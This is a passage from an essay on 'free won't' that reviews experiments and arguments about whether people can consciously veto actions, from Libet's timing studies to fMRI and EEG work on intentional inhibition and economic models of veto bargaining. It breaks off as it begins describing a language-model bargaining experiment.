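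The researchers ran the network for about six million steps with no sensory input, so that only noise could set off a circuit. Activity in a circuit sometimes rose a little and died away, and sometimes kept growing until nearly the whole circuit was active. The researchers call this second outcome "ignition" and treat it as the model's decision to act. They then sorted the peaks of activity by height.

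In 10 of the 12 circuits, the peaks fell into separate groups, with low peaks in one or more groups and full ignitions in another. No peaks fell in the gap between the low peaks and the ignitions, so activity that rose past the low peaks always went on to ignition. Applause between movements of a symphony can behave the same way. A few people clapping soon stop, but if enough join in, the rest of the audience follows. The other two circuits never fully ignited, so the researchers left them out.

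The threshold ranged from 10 to 70 per cent of a circuit's maximum activity. If the brain works like this, some actions may become hard to stop at an earlier stage than others, and there may be no single point of no return.

The simulation offers a possible mechanism, but it does not include any attempt to stop a circuit from igniting. It shows that activity past the threshold will continue if left alone, whereas the point of no return in people concerns what happens when they try to stop. The Berlin players and the people at the mouse button both halted some movements that had already begun, so the brain can evidently interrupt a movement after whatever corresponds to ignition. The model's steps also do not yield a prediction that the limit should be 200 ms rather than, for example, 100 ms.

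### The measured limit and Libet's 100 ms

Libet allowed 100 ms for a veto, from the corrected W time of −150 ms to his deadline of −50 ms. If the true deadline were 200 ms before the muscle burst, people would become aware of the urge 50 ms too late to veto it. Matsuhashi and Hallett's experiment with tones gave a later limit, 130 ms before movement. The table shows how much time each deadline would leave for different estimates of W.

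| Average W time | Deadline at −200 ms | Deadline at −130 ms | Deadline at −50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| −245 ms (Dominik and colleagues, corrected) | 45 ms | 115 ms | 195 ms |
| −200 ms (Libet, uncorrected) | None | 70 ms | 150 ms |
| −150 ms (Libet, corrected) | None | 20 ms | 100 ms |
| −122 ms (Braun and colleagues' average) | None | None | 72 ms |

However, the three deadlines measure different things. The 200 and 130 ms figures are the latest times at which a light or tone can appear and still prevent the movement. They include the time people need to perceive the signal, recognise what it means and start the stop process. Libet's 50 ms is the last moment at which the cortex can still intervene, after all those steps.

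In the race model, a stop signal works only if the stop process finishes before the go process. If stopping takes about 200 ms, a signal that arrives less than 200 ms before the movement will usually fail to stop it. We should therefore expect a limit of about 200 ms even if the brain could block the movement until almost the last moment. The Berlin result is compatible with Libet's deadline and does not show that a movement is already settled 200 ms in advance. The limit for tones may be later partly because people tend to react faster to sounds than to lights.

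A veto that people decide on themselves may take more or less time than the players needed to stop. A person who notices an urge does not have to wait for a light, which should save some time, but they have to decide whether to act on the urge, while the players only had to follow a rule. An experiment by Trevena and Miller (2010), which Mele describes, suggests that such a decision can be quick. They told people to press a key after only about half of the tones they heard and not to decide in advance. When people did press, muscle activity began about 150 ms after the tone, as it did when they had to press after every tone. However, some of them may have decided before the tone despite the instructions, and the experiment timed decisions to move, not decisions to refrain.

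If a self-chosen stop takes as long as an instructed one, awareness of the urge at −150 ms comes too late to prevent the muscle burst in an average trial. People could prevent it only if they could stop within about 150 ms instead of the usual 200 ms, or if they became aware of the urge unusually early. No experiment has yet timed a veto of this kind, because nobody knows exactly when a person starts to make one.

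Libet's window also ends earlier than it needs to for most practical purposes, because he wanted to know whether people could prevent the muscle burst. After the burst, the finger took about another 120 ms to release the mouse button, and people could still stop during part of that time. Reaching for a phone takes even longer, and the woman on the sofa stopped after her arm had started moving.

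## Brain activity when people decide not to act

In the Berlin game, players stopped because a light turned red, but the woman on the sofa stopped because she wanted to finish her chapter. Psychologists call her kind of stopping intentional inhibition, which means holding back a prepared action by choice, without an outside signal. Since 2007, researchers have scanned people's brains during intentional inhibition, and some thought they had found a "veto area" that cancels actions.

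### Cancelling a key press by choice

In *To do or not to do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) adapted Libet's task for an fMRI scanner. Fifteen right-handed people watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked. On some trials, which they chose themselves, they had to prepare the press and then cancel it at the last possible moment. After every trial, they reported where the hand had been when they formed the intention to press, even if they had not pressed. They cancelled on 45.5 per cent of trials. Unlike participants in Libet's preset-time experiment, who knew before each trial that they would not move, they were free to leave the decision until late.

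Brass and Haggard then compared average brain activity in cancelled and completed trials. Three areas were more active in cancelled trials. The dorsal fronto-median cortex (dFMC), on the midline of the brain above the eyes, attracted the most attention. The others were the front of the left insula, a region inside the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes, and a groove along the side of the temporal lobe. According to the Society for Neuroscience's press release *Area Responsible for ‘Self-Control’ Found in the Human Brain* (2007), the dFMC difference was largest in the people who cancelled most often.

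In the opposite comparison, completed trials produced more activity than cancelled ones in areas that carry out movements, as expected, since the finger had moved. But activity did not differ significantly in the supplementary motor area or the area just in front of it, the pre-SMA, both of which help to prepare voluntary movements. Brass and Haggard concluded that people had prepared the key press equally in both kinds of trial. This was just as important to the argument as the first comparison, because without equal preparation, the "cancelled" trials might simply have been trials in which nobody was about to act.

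They also found that dFMC activity was higher when activity in the motor cortex was lower. This fits with the dFMC suppressing movements, although a correlation cannot show which area affects the other. In Scientific American's *Impulse Stopping*, Brass suggested two ways the suppression might work. It could act directly on the motor cortex or on areas that form the intention to move. The first resembles Libet's veto, while the second is closer to changing one's mind.

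The insula probably has a different role. According to Scientific American's *Saying no to yourself*, Brass and Haggard interpreted its activity as frustration, or a sense of let-down at not having acted. That is plausible, but the dFMC's activity might be a reaction to cancelling too, because fMRI is too slow to show whether it came before the person cancelled or just afterwards.

Brass and Haggard believed they had found the first clear basis in the brain for the common view that people can hold back from doing something they genuinely want to do. The blogger Neurocritic (2007), in *To Do or Not To Do*, was doubtful, because pressing a key in a scanner involves none of the desire that someone feels when gambling or taking cocaine. The participants pressed the key because they had agreed to, and probably none of them cared much whether they pressed it.

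### What, when and whether

In 2008 Brass and Haggard built the result into a broader model, which divides a voluntary action into three decisions: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. The woman on the sofa could reach for her phone or her tea, reach now or at the end of the page, or leave the phone alone. In Libet's main experiment the students mostly decided when to act, while experiments on the veto concern the decision whether to act.

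Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, trace the division of intentional action into "what", "when" and "whether" decisions to Marjan Jahanshahi and Chris Frith. In 1998, Jahanshahi and Frith thought the division reasonable in principle but saw no good evidence that separate brain circuits make the three decisions. Ten years later, Brass and Haggard argued that such evidence existed and that the circuits lay at different points along the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Experimenters had studied "what" by letting people choose between responses, and "when" by letting them choose the moment to lift a finger. "Whether" was much harder to study, because someone who decides not to act does nothing that an experimenter can measure.

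### The marble task

In 2009 Simone Kühn, Haggard and Brass introduced a task in which people have a stronger tendency to act. A white marble sits at the top of a ramp on a screen and, after a second or two, starts to roll. If it turns green as it starts rolling, the person has to press a button quickly to stop it before it smashes. If it stays white, the person may press the button to stop it or hold back and let it roll. The researchers again found more dFMC activity when people held back than when they pressed.

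In *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, Schel, Kühn, Brass, Haggard and colleagues (2014) used the task with 24 adults, who also did a stop-signal task in the scanner. Sixty per cent of the marbles turned green, and the computer kept adjusting their speed so that people had to hurry. Participants caught 63 per cent of the green marbles, pressing after about 301 milliseconds (ms) on average. White marbles took almost half a second longer to roll down, to give people time to choose, and when people pressed, they did so after about 372 ms. They had to stop half the white marbles without counting or following a pattern, and they let about half roll.

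The design allows several comparisons, which differ in what they can show.

| Comparison | What differs | Areas with more activity |
|---|---|---|
| Let a white marble roll, against stopping a green one | Choosing, and not pressing | Large areas at the sides of the frontal lobes, parietal areas and pre-SMA |
| Stop a white marble, against stopping a green one | Choosing | Mostly the same areas |
| Let a white marble roll, against stopping a white one | Not pressing | Visual areas and several smaller ones, including part of the left frontal lobe, but not the dFMC |

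The last comparison is the closest to the one Brass and Haggard had made, but it found no difference in dFMC activity. A difference appeared only when Schel and colleagues took into account how many green marbles had come just before. The dFMC was more active when people let a white marble roll than when they stopped it if the marble followed another white one, but less active if it followed three green ones in a row.

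This result depends on a lenient statistical test. A scan like this divides the brain into about 50,000 small cubes, and the researchers counted a cube if its difference would arise by chance in fewer than one cube in 1,000. If the cubes were independent, about 50 would pass by chance. The researchers also required at least ten neighbouring cubes to pass together, and the patch in the dFMC had 79, so chance is not an obvious explanation. But the result is weaker evidence than their main results, for which they used a stricter test.

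The direction of the effect is a bigger problem for the idea of a veto area. After a run of green marbles, people pressed faster and held back less often, so the tendency to press was presumably strongest then. If the dFMC vetoes actions, it should have been most active at that point, but it was least active. Schel and colleagues suggest that the drive to act and the tendency to inhibit weaken each other, which would explain why people find it hard to resist a craving. That could explain why people held back less often after several green marbles. It explains less well the trials in which they did hold back, because something must have stopped them, and the dFMC's low activity makes it a poor candidate.

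### Did people decide in advance?

A participant in Brass and Haggard's experiment could have decided at the start of a trial not to press, watched the clock for a while and then reported a time. Walsh and colleagues (2010), in *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action*, distinguish this kind of early decision, in which a person never begins to prepare, from a late decision to stop an action already in preparation, and only the late kind is a veto.

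Brass and Haggard could reply that the areas that prepare movements were equally active in both kinds of trial. This is evidence of preparation, but it is not very strong. Failing to find a difference among 15 people does not show that there was none, and people who have already decided to cancel can still get ready to press if instructed to. Mele raised the same difficulty about Libet's preset-time experiment.

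The marble task makes it harder to decide early. People could not tell whether the next marble would turn green, so they had to be ready to press every time. Their choices were also close to random, so they were evidently not just alternating between pressing and holding back. On a scale from 0 for an unpredictable sequence to 1 for a fully predictable one, their choices scored 0.807, while randomly generated sequences scored 0.801.

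But a person who is ready to press can also have decided, before the marble moves, "If it's green I'll press, and if it's white I'll leave it." When the marble stays white, this person does not have to cancel anything. The choice could also vary randomly from one marble to the next, since a random choice can be made early as easily as late.

Schel and colleagues concede that they cannot completely rule out early decisions. People held back less often after a run of green marbles, which the researchers take as a sign that people were deciding on the spot. However, such a run could affect a plan made before the next marble just as easily as a decision made while it was rolling. Their suggestion to put electrodes on the arm in future studies is more promising, because these could show whether the muscles had begun to contract before people held back, as the calf electrode did in the Berlin game.

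### Timing an action that never happens

Haggard (2018) calls the capacity to hold back an action "negative volition" and says that behavioural science normally starts by observing that a person acted. Intentional inhibition has no signal at the start and no movement at the end.

Brass and Haggard used the reported W time instead. On cancelled trials, they relied on people to say when they had intended to act. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the neurofunctional bases of intentional action*, object that the timing of the inhibition in such experiments is a guess. I doubt that this matters much for finding where activity occurs, because the blood-oxygen signal rises and falls over many seconds, so an error of a few tenths of a second hardly changes the result. But it matters a great deal for the claim that the activity cancelled the movement, because such activity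 has to come after the preparation and before the point of no return.

EEG is fast enough in principle to show this order. Walsh and colleagues, who included Brass and Haggard, recorded 16 people in a version of the 2007 task but excluded two from the analysis, one who blinked too much and one who could not judge the times. The other 14 cancelled 49.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 41 to 60 per cent. They could report when they had felt the intention to press, even on trials they cancelled.

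The team aligned the recordings to these reports because there was no muscle burst to use instead. They expected the reports to vary so much that a brief change in voltage would blur and perhaps vanish in the average. They therefore measured the strength of rhythms between 8 and 24 cycles per second, which weaken while people prepare to move and as they move, then recover after the movement ends. These changes last longer, so a small alignment error affects their average less.

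This is a sensible workaround, but the problem remains. W times are hard to trust even when people move, and on cancelled trials there is no movement from which to measure how early the intention came. A difference between cancelled and completed trials shortly after W could therefore be the veto or the first effect of an earlier decision. The marble task has a better starting point because the experimenter knows when the marble began to roll. This shows when people could start choosing, but not when those who held back decided to do so.

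### Choosing or holding back?

People who let a white marble roll both make a choice and refrain from pressing, while people who catch a green one do neither. Most of the areas that were active when people let a white marble roll were also active when they chose to stop one, so the activity in these areas must have more to do with choosing than with holding back.

Timing provides similar evidence. The review *A new model for freedom of movement using connectomic analysis* (2022) describes an EEG experiment that compared people who chose whether to act with people who followed instructions. Both action and inhibition took longer when people chose for themselves, perhaps because they needed the extra time to choose.

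The instructions in these experiments make the objection stronger. *“Free won’t” after a beer or two* (2020) points out that researchers usually encourage participants to act and to hold back about equally often. The marble players even had two baskets to fill, so letting a marble roll may have been the second of two ordinary options, like pressing the left button instead of the right. By contrast, the woman on the sofa had to interrupt something she was already doing.

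Schel and colleagues reply that choosing cannot be the whole explanation, because some brain areas were more active when people let white marbles roll than when they stopped them, and both were free choices. This is a good reply, but the two kinds of trial also looked different, because the marble kept moving when people let it roll. The researchers think this probably explains the extra activity in visual areas, and it could also explain part of the remaining difference.

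The comparison with the stop-signal task also suggests that choice does not fully explain this activity. When a green arrow turned red, the same 24 people had to withhold their response, with no choice about it. Yet successful stops, compared with ordinary responses, involved much the same network as letting a white marble roll, including the pre-SMA and areas at the sides of the frontal lobes. These areas may help to hold back a movement whatever the reason for stopping. They may instead respond to anything that interrupts a routine, since white marbles and red arrows were both less common than the events that required a quick press.

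How often people let marbles roll was unrelated to how fast they could stop at a red arrow (the correlation was 0.18). Schel and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are not directly comparable. But the marble task does not measure an ability to stop. People who let half the marbles roll were following instructions, so we should not expect them to stop faster at a red arrow.

In Brass and Haggard's experiment, people freely chose whether to press or cancel, so free choice alone does not explain why the dFMC was more active when they cancelled. However, cancelling late requires a second decision that reverses the plan, while someone who presses can just carry on with it. The extra activity could reflect making this second decision rather than carrying it out.

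### Is there a veto area?

Later studies do not support a distinct veto area. In *Choosing not to act* (2014), Schel, Ridderinkhof and Crone combined the 24 adults' marble data with new data from 19 children aged 10 to 12. They tested the spot in the dFMC that Kühn and her co-authors had reported. Testing one chosen spot can detect smaller effects than searching the whole brain, but they still found no difference in activity between holding back and pressing. They also found no difference in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that researchers consider important for stopping at a signal.

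The same study casts doubt on how far these tasks measure self-control. Adults who described themselves as more impulsive (acting without thinking or not planning ahead) let more marbles roll. If holding back in this task took the kind of self-control that impulsive people lack, they should have let fewer roll.

Zapparoli and colleagues studied all three decisions of the what-when-whether model in the same 32 people. Participants chose for themselves when a traffic light was yellow and followed instructions when it was red or green. In one task they chose which finger to move, in another whether to move at once or after about two seconds, and in the third whether to move at all. The pre-SMA and a neighbouring area were active in all three. When the researchers compared decisions not to move with decisions to move, they found only weak trends, in the lower part of the frontal lobes, and wrote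 that their search for a veto signal "was not successful".

This is evidence against a brain area for deciding not to act in general, but it does not rule out a late veto. Participants had to make their decision when the light appeared and remember it for 3 to 4.5 seconds, until a signal to respond. Someone who decided not to move therefore had no movement under way to cancel.

Activity in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, distinguished deciding whether to act from the other two decisions. People with more of this activity lost less time when they had to choose for themselves. Zapparoli and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to act requires more cooperation between the two halves. This is very different from a single area vetoing an action.

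Combining experiments has not confirmed the veto area either. The 2017 meta-analysis by Zapparoli and colleagues found that the "whether" decision involved areas further forward on the inner surface of the frontal lobe than the other two decisions, as Brass and Haggard had proposed. But only four of its 15 studies dealt with "whether", and the cluster rested on three reported locations. Its centre was about two centimetres from Kühn's spot in the dFMC. The researchers also searched a large database of other experiments and found the same division between areas when people were only following cues. They concluded that these are general-purpose areas for action, which become more active when people decide for themselves.

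A newer meta-analysis, *Functional localization and categorization of intentional decisions in humans* (2021), grouped experiments by the kind of decision people made. Holding back consistently involved parietal and prefrontal areas on both sides, the right premotor cortex and the pre-SMA. Simple choices between actions also involved all these areas. *Impact of cardiac interoception cues and confidence on voluntary decisions* (2020) likewise links decisions to withhold an action to the pre-SMA, the front of the insula and areas at the side of the frontal lobe, and does not list the dFMC.

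The best remaining evidence for the dFMC comes from experiments, cited by Schel, Ridderinkhof and Crone, in which it was more active when people chose to stop gambling or resisted a craving for a cigarette. A smoker who resists also has to think about why, and the dFMC's role may be in that thinking. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2012), in *Intentional inhibition of human action*, propose that intentional inhibition, unlike stopping at a signal, depends on representing the longer-term consequences of an action. The choice about a white marble has no such consequences, which might explain why dFMC activity is so hard to find in the marble task. On this view, though, the dFMC would help supply a reason for stopping, and other parts of the brain could do the stopping.

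People do not need a dedicated brain area to veto their actions. They may cancel a movement with much the same areas they use to choose one, just as a driver uses the same foot to accelerate and to brake. Libet held that conscious will can cancel actions but not start them, and the overlap does not support this distinction.

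## Whether the veto itself begins unconsciously

Libet treated vetoes as special because he thought that they, unlike urges, may begin with the conscious person. His reason did not depend on where in the brain vetoes occur. Critics replied that if the brain prepares an urge before the person is aware of it, it probably prepares a veto in the same way.

### The regress argument

Libet considered this objection himself. In steps, it runs:

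1. Unconscious brain activity leads up to every conscious event.
2. A conscious veto is a conscious event.
3. So unconscious brain activity leads up to every conscious veto.
4. A choice that begins in unconscious brain activity is not an exercise of conscious free will.
5. So a conscious veto is not an exercise of conscious free will.

The first premise is Libet's own half-second theory of awareness. The fourth premise is the standard he used to deny that conscious will starts movements. Adding a second conscious check that could cancel the veto would not help, because that check would also begin unconsciously, so the argument may lead to a regress.

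The half-second is also hard to fit into the time available. On Libet's figures, a veto has to take effect at least 50 milliseconds (ms) before the muscle burst. If half a second of unconscious activity must come first, it has to start about 550 ms before the burst, which is when the readiness potential (RP) began in his unplanned movements. The brain would have to start cancelling the movement just as it started preparing it, about 400 ms before the person was aware of the urge to move.

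### Libet's reply

Libet denied that the first premise applies to vetoes. He called the veto a "control function" and argued that controlling an urge is different from becoming aware of one. He wrote that no theory of mind and brain, even one on which mental events are brain events, logically requires that specific brain activity come before a control function and determine it. He also knew of no experiment that had found such activity.

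Neither point is strong. Logic does not require brain activity to come before an urge either, and Libet found that activity only by recording it. He had no recordings of spontaneous vetoes, so he could conclude little from the lack of evidence. In *Volition and the readiness potential*, Gomes (1999) quotes Libet's 1985 admission that his results did not rule out earlier brain processes as the origin of a veto.

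The psychologist Max Velmans, in *Preconscious Free Will* (2003), adds that vetoes would have to be strangely quick. To decide against an act for personal or social reasons, people have to remember or imagine its possible consequences. Yet on Libet's account, the brain takes about 350 ms to produce a simple wish to flex the wrist, while the more complicated decision to veto an act needs no preparation and fits into the last 150 ms. Libet could answer that people often rely on an earlier decision, but that decision would then have helped prepare the veto.

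In his second defence, Libet distinguished awareness from its content. He conceded that becoming aware of a veto might take some unconscious activity, but held that the decision to veto, which is the content of this awareness, might not. His evidence came from experiments in which he stimulated the brain's sensory pathways. People could correctly detect a signal without being aware of it, and needed about 400 ms more stimulation to become aware of it.

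The detection experiments count against Libet, because in them the content came first and awareness came later. If vetoes follow the same pattern, the decision to veto exists before the person is aware of it and is unconscious by Libet's standard. If the decision and the awareness arrive together, the brain must have spent several hundred milliseconds preparing awareness of a decision that the person had not yet made. Distinguishing a decision from awareness of it would also preserve the idea that people consciously start actions, since one could equally say that only awareness of the wish to move begins unconsciously.

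Libet's more modest position was that the factors behind a veto may develop unconsciously, as long as they do not settle what the person decides. That is easier to defend, but something must still settle the decision. As Velmans describes, Libet proposed a "conscious mental field", a non-physical field that arises from brain activity and can affect that activity in turn. He thought researchers could test the idea by looking for communication between parts of the brain that no nerve pathway connects. Velmans objects that they would first have to rule out physical routes, such as the brain's electromagnetic field, and that it is unclear how anything non-physical could affect a physical brain.

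Velmans also thought there were already signs that people prepare unconsciously to hold back movements. In one experiment, adults and children lifted one finger and tried to keep the others still. When they succeeded, the voltage before the movement was more positive than when other fingers moved too. Rifle shooters showed a similar positive shift before pulling the trigger if they had to hold the rifle steady, but not if a support held it. Libet replied that none of these people were cancelling a voluntary act they had begun, and Velmans agreed. Keeping a rifle still is part of shooting, so these results provide little evidence about deciding not to shoot.

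### Brain activity before a choice to delay

In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for the evidence that Libet said was missing. To avoid the problem of timing an action that never happens, they studied people who held back only briefly before pressing a key.

Each of the 560 trials began with a grey warning circle. Half a second after it vanished, a coloured circle appeared, and its colour indicated what to do. In 43 per cent of trials people had to press as fast as they could, and in 14 per cent they had to delay the press, but as briefly as possible. In 28 per cent they chose between the two, and were instructed not to decide until they saw the colour. The remaining trials required no press and were included to keep people alert. People earned a small reward for pressing fast when the colour required it, so they had a reason to be ready on every trial.

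The researchers could not observe the free choices directly, so they split each person's response times in the free trials at the median and counted the faster half as decisions to act and the slower half as decisions to inhibit. Fast and delayed presses differed by around 600 ms.

While people wait for a signal they expect, a slow negative voltage called the contingent negative variation builds up over the scalp. Filevich and colleagues measured it in 13 people during the last 150 ms before the coloured circle appeared. In free trials, it was larger before fast presses than before delayed ones. In instructed trials, where people could not know the colour in advance, there was no reliable difference.

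The table gives the size of the difference in each 50 ms window, calculated from the published test results. This size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across the 13 people. A positive number means a larger build-up before fast presses.

| Time before the coloured circle | Free choices | Instructed presses |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 100 ms | 0.50 (*p* = 0.097) | −0.16 (*p* = 0.56) |
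| 100 to 50 ms | 0.71 (*p* = 0.024) | −0.18 (*p* = 0.52) |
| 50 to 0 ms | 0.22 (*p* = 0.44) | −0.29 (*p* = 0.31) |

The main test asked whether the gap between fast and delayed presses depended on who had made the choice, and it gave *p* = 0.030. A similar test over a wider set of electrodes gave a *p* value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the free choices, only the middle window has a *p* value below 0.05, and correcting for three comparisons would raise it to about 0.07. This is modest evidence from a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge. Despite the word "predicts" in the article's subtitle, the researchers compared averages and did not measure how often the EEG could have predicted a single choice.

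Drowsiness might cause both a small build-up and a slow press, without any decision to delay. The researchers reply that lapses of attention slow people by much less than 600 ms, and that drowsiness should have affected the instructed presses too. Free choices also took about 90 ms longer than instructed ones, which suggests that people were deciding after the colour appeared. These points answer the simplest version of the worry well.

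The sorting of the trials is harder to defend. A median split labels half of a person's free choices as inhibition, whatever the person decided. If people had been choosing between two distinct responses, their response times should have formed two clusters, but these were less clear in free trials than in instructed ones. The delays were also not vetoes in Libet's sense, because people still pressed each time, only later.

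It is also doubtful that the early activity was the start of a decision to inhibit. Before a delay, people showed less preparation for pressing, and no other activity increased. They may have held back because the weaker preparation made the press easier to withhold.

Bianco, Berchicci and colleagues (2017), in *The proactive self-control of actions*, did find extra brain activity when people decided not to respond. Sixteen participants had 1.5 seconds to decide whether to respond to an upcoming picture, then another 1.5 seconds to prepare. A negative voltage over the front of the head grew larger when they decided not to respond than when they decided to respond, and the difference was clear by the last half-second of the decision period. Activity over the areas that prepare movements rose equally in both cases until the decision period ended. But the researchers didn't record when participants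 became aware of their decision, so the frontal activity could have come before, during or after that moment. The participants were also deciding in advance, with no movement yet under way to cancel.

### Does the time-locking criticism apply?

Filevich and colleagues avoided the time-locking problems that weakened the evidence for unconscious decisions to move. They aligned the EEG to the coloured circle, whose timing the computer controlled, instead of averaging backwards from a movement. They also compared the same moments across different trials rather than early and late moments within the same trial.

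The accumulator model offers another way to interpret their result. If activity in the motor system happens to be high when the coloured circle appears, a person will be more inclined to press at once. The experiment with unexpected clicks showed a similar pattern, although people in it had no choice about whether to respond. Filevich and colleagues themselves suggest that random fluctuations may be part of the cause. On this reading, the difference they found is real, but before the colour appeared the brain had not unconsciously decided to delay.

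Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, says that the experiment seems to refute Libet's claim that there is no evidence of unconscious activity before a veto. The experiment does provide some such evidence, at least for delays. But it does not refute his fallback position that unconscious factors may influence a veto without determining it, because such an influence would produce a difference between averages. Almost any result short of perfect prediction would fit this position equally well, so the experiment gives it little support.

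### Changing the choice with unseen arrows

A difference in earlier brain activity does not prove that the activity affected the choice. In 2014 Parkinson and Haggard tried to influence choices directly. Their participants had to press a key quickly at one target, withhold the press at another, and choose for themselves at a third. Just before each target, the researchers showed an arrow, masked so that participants did not consciously see it. The arrow matched the target for pressing, matched the target for withholding, or was neutral.

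An unseen arrow can help or hinder the response it suggests, depending on its timing. The first experiment used a timing that normally helps. People pressed faster, but they did not choose to press more often. The second experiment used a timing that normally hinders, and arrows that suggested pressing made people choose to withhold the press more often.

*Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* describes the usual explanation for this reversal, which goes back to a 1998 experiment by Eimer and Schlaghecken. An unseen arrow partly activates a response, which the motor system then automatically suppresses. If the target appears during the suppression, people respond more slowly and make more errors when that response is required. Parkinson and Haggard's arrows presumably had the same effect on the key press, so people were less ready to press when they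 had to choose a moment later.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than a difference in EEG, because the researchers decided which arrow to show. It also counts against the idea that holding back is specially protected from unconscious influence, because the arrows that triggered suppression changed people's choices, while those that sped up pressing did not.

But influencing a choice is different from making it. A shopper who has skipped lunch may buy more biscuits without connecting the two, but she still chooses them. The participants also had no reason to prefer pressing or withholding, so a small influence could easily change what they did. An unseen arrow would probably have much less effect on someone who is trying not to shout at a child.

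### Can a choice that begins unconsciously be free?

Even if every veto begins unconsciously, Libet's conclusion still requires the fourth premise, that a choice that begins unconsciously is not free. Velmans rejects this premise. He believes that people make free choices preconsciously, before they become aware of having made them.

Velmans points out that we may call a mental process "conscious" because we are aware of it as it goes on, because we are aware only of its result, or because consciousness affects how it runs. When people read, they are aware of the words and of understanding them, but not of how they recognise the letters. He thinks decisions are similar, in that people are aware of the result and can observe a little of the process, but their awareness does not carry it out.

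Velmans thinks the choice is still the person's own, because a person includes the unconscious and preconscious parts of the mind as well as the conscious part. These parts weigh the options against the person's needs and goals and estimate the consequences, and he sees no reason to require more. He accepts that the process may be fully determined.

Libet found Velmans's view unacceptable. If it were right, people would merely become aware of choices that had begun unconsciously. Libet argued that we do not hold people responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure, so we should not treat an unconscious choice by a healthy person as free.

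A good answer to Libet's question is that a veto can depend on a person's reasons even if it begins unconsciously, and a seizure can't. Someone having a seizure may knock over a cup of tea whether or not a child is sitting underneath. The woman on the sofa stopped reaching for her phone because she wanted to finish her chapter, and she would probably have picked it up if she had been expecting news from a hospital. We excuse a seizure but credit her with the veto because of this difference, even though both may begin unconsciously.

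But if the choice is over by the time people feel themselves choosing, as Velmans holds, it is not obvious why we blame them more for what they do knowingly. Gomes also identifies the free agent with a system in the brain, one that selects actions according to a person's aims and values. But he thinks that when people become aware of an intention before acting on it, this awareness can affect their final decision. They can then consider doing otherwise, and he counts only such deliberate acts as fully free. He considers impulsive acts partly free, because they come from the person but the person did not consider any alternative.

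Ota objects that replies of this kind leave out how people experience their freedom. People feel that they start their actions by willing them and that nothing causes the willing. If unconscious activity does cause it, this experience is misleading, even if the action can still be free. Ota extends this to the experience of holding back. Gomes explains the feeling in a way that makes it less of an error. People have no access to the causes of their choices, so the choices seem to have none, but people haven't observed that a cause is absent.

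### What remains of free won't

In Libet's version of free won't, when someone stops her hand from moving, her conscious will stops it, and nothing earlier in her brain determined that it would. The experiments have not ruled this out, but it requires an exception to Libet's own findings about awareness, and he had no positive evidence for that exception.

For Velmans, the same event is ordinary self-control, in which her brain compared the phone with the chapter, stopped her hand and produced the feeling of having decided. Anyone who accepts this can keep the veto but must give up Libet's reason for denying that people freely start their actions, because if stopping can be her own act despite beginning unconsciously, so can reaching for the phone.

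Gomes doubts that "veto" is the right word for many of the cases Libet had in mind. A man who holds back a sneeze is opposing something that happens to him, but Libet's students would have felt that the intention to flex was their own. When they let it pass, perhaps they had only come close to a final decision. If so, refraining required no power beyond the ability to decide, which they did not use on that occasion. This explanation does not fit the woman on the sofa, who interrupted her own action when her hand was already on its way to the phone.

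## How much a person controls with only a veto

A veto is the same formal power whether or not it begins consciously, and whether it stops a hand movement, a budget or a computer program. Economists and political scientists have studied situations where one party makes all the proposals and another can only refuse them. In their models, a veto protects its holder from any outcome worse than the one that follows a refusal. But the holder cannot use it to bring about an option that nobody has proposed, and limited information and time restrict how well the holder can use it.

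### Take it or leave it

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An "agenda setter" makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and a refusal leaves the status quo in place. The paper is about votes on public spending, but the model is easiest to understand with a single veto holder and outcomes on a line.

Suppose the veto holder's ideal outcome is 0, the proposer's is 10, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. If the status quo is −4, the veto holder will accept anything from −4 to 4. The proposer offers 4, the closest of these to 10. The veto holder accepts but is no better off than after a refusal, because 4 is as far from 0 as −4 is. Both prefer 0 to the status quo, but the proposer has no reason to offer it.

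| Status quo | Veto holder accepts | Proposer offers | Veto holder's distance from ideal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 to 3 | Nothing new | 3, then 3 |
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 4, then 4 |
| −8 | −8 to 8 | 8 | 8, then 8 |
| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 12, then 10 |

When the status quo is −12, the proposer gets exactly what they want. The veto holder gains a little only because the proposer does not want to go beyond 10. The worse the status quo is for the veto holder, the more the proposer can get.

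Romer and Rosenthal applied this to school districts in Oregon. A district could raise tax without asking voters up to a limit, which was based on its spending in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. Voters had to approve anything above that. Where the 1916 figure was low, a refusal could leave the schools with almost nothing, so the model predicts that these districts will spend more than similar districts with a high figure. The two economists had not yet tested this prediction. Oddly, it implies that voters may be better off if the school board can impose some tax without their consent.

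The model assumes that the proposer knows what the veto holder will accept. A proposer who does not know has to choose between asking for less and risking a refusal. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that the proposer's best plan may then be to offer a menu of everything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. The veto holder often gets her ideal outcome this way, but choosing from a menu gives her more control than a veto does. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) finds that a proposer who also controls what the veto holder learns can regain some of the advantage.

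The model also allows only one proposal. If the proposer can try again, a veto holder who expects a better offer has a reason to hold out. With a group of voters, however, repeated proposals can help the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which an agenda setter who can keep making proposals gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial status quo. No single voter has a veto under majority rule, so she can win each step with a different majority. She could not do this to one person with a veto, who could refuse any step that left them worse off.

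### Options that never reach a vote

An experiment in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows what a veto can and cannot do. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, played three representatives who each tried to get the most points for their own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and the plan passed only if all three voted yes.

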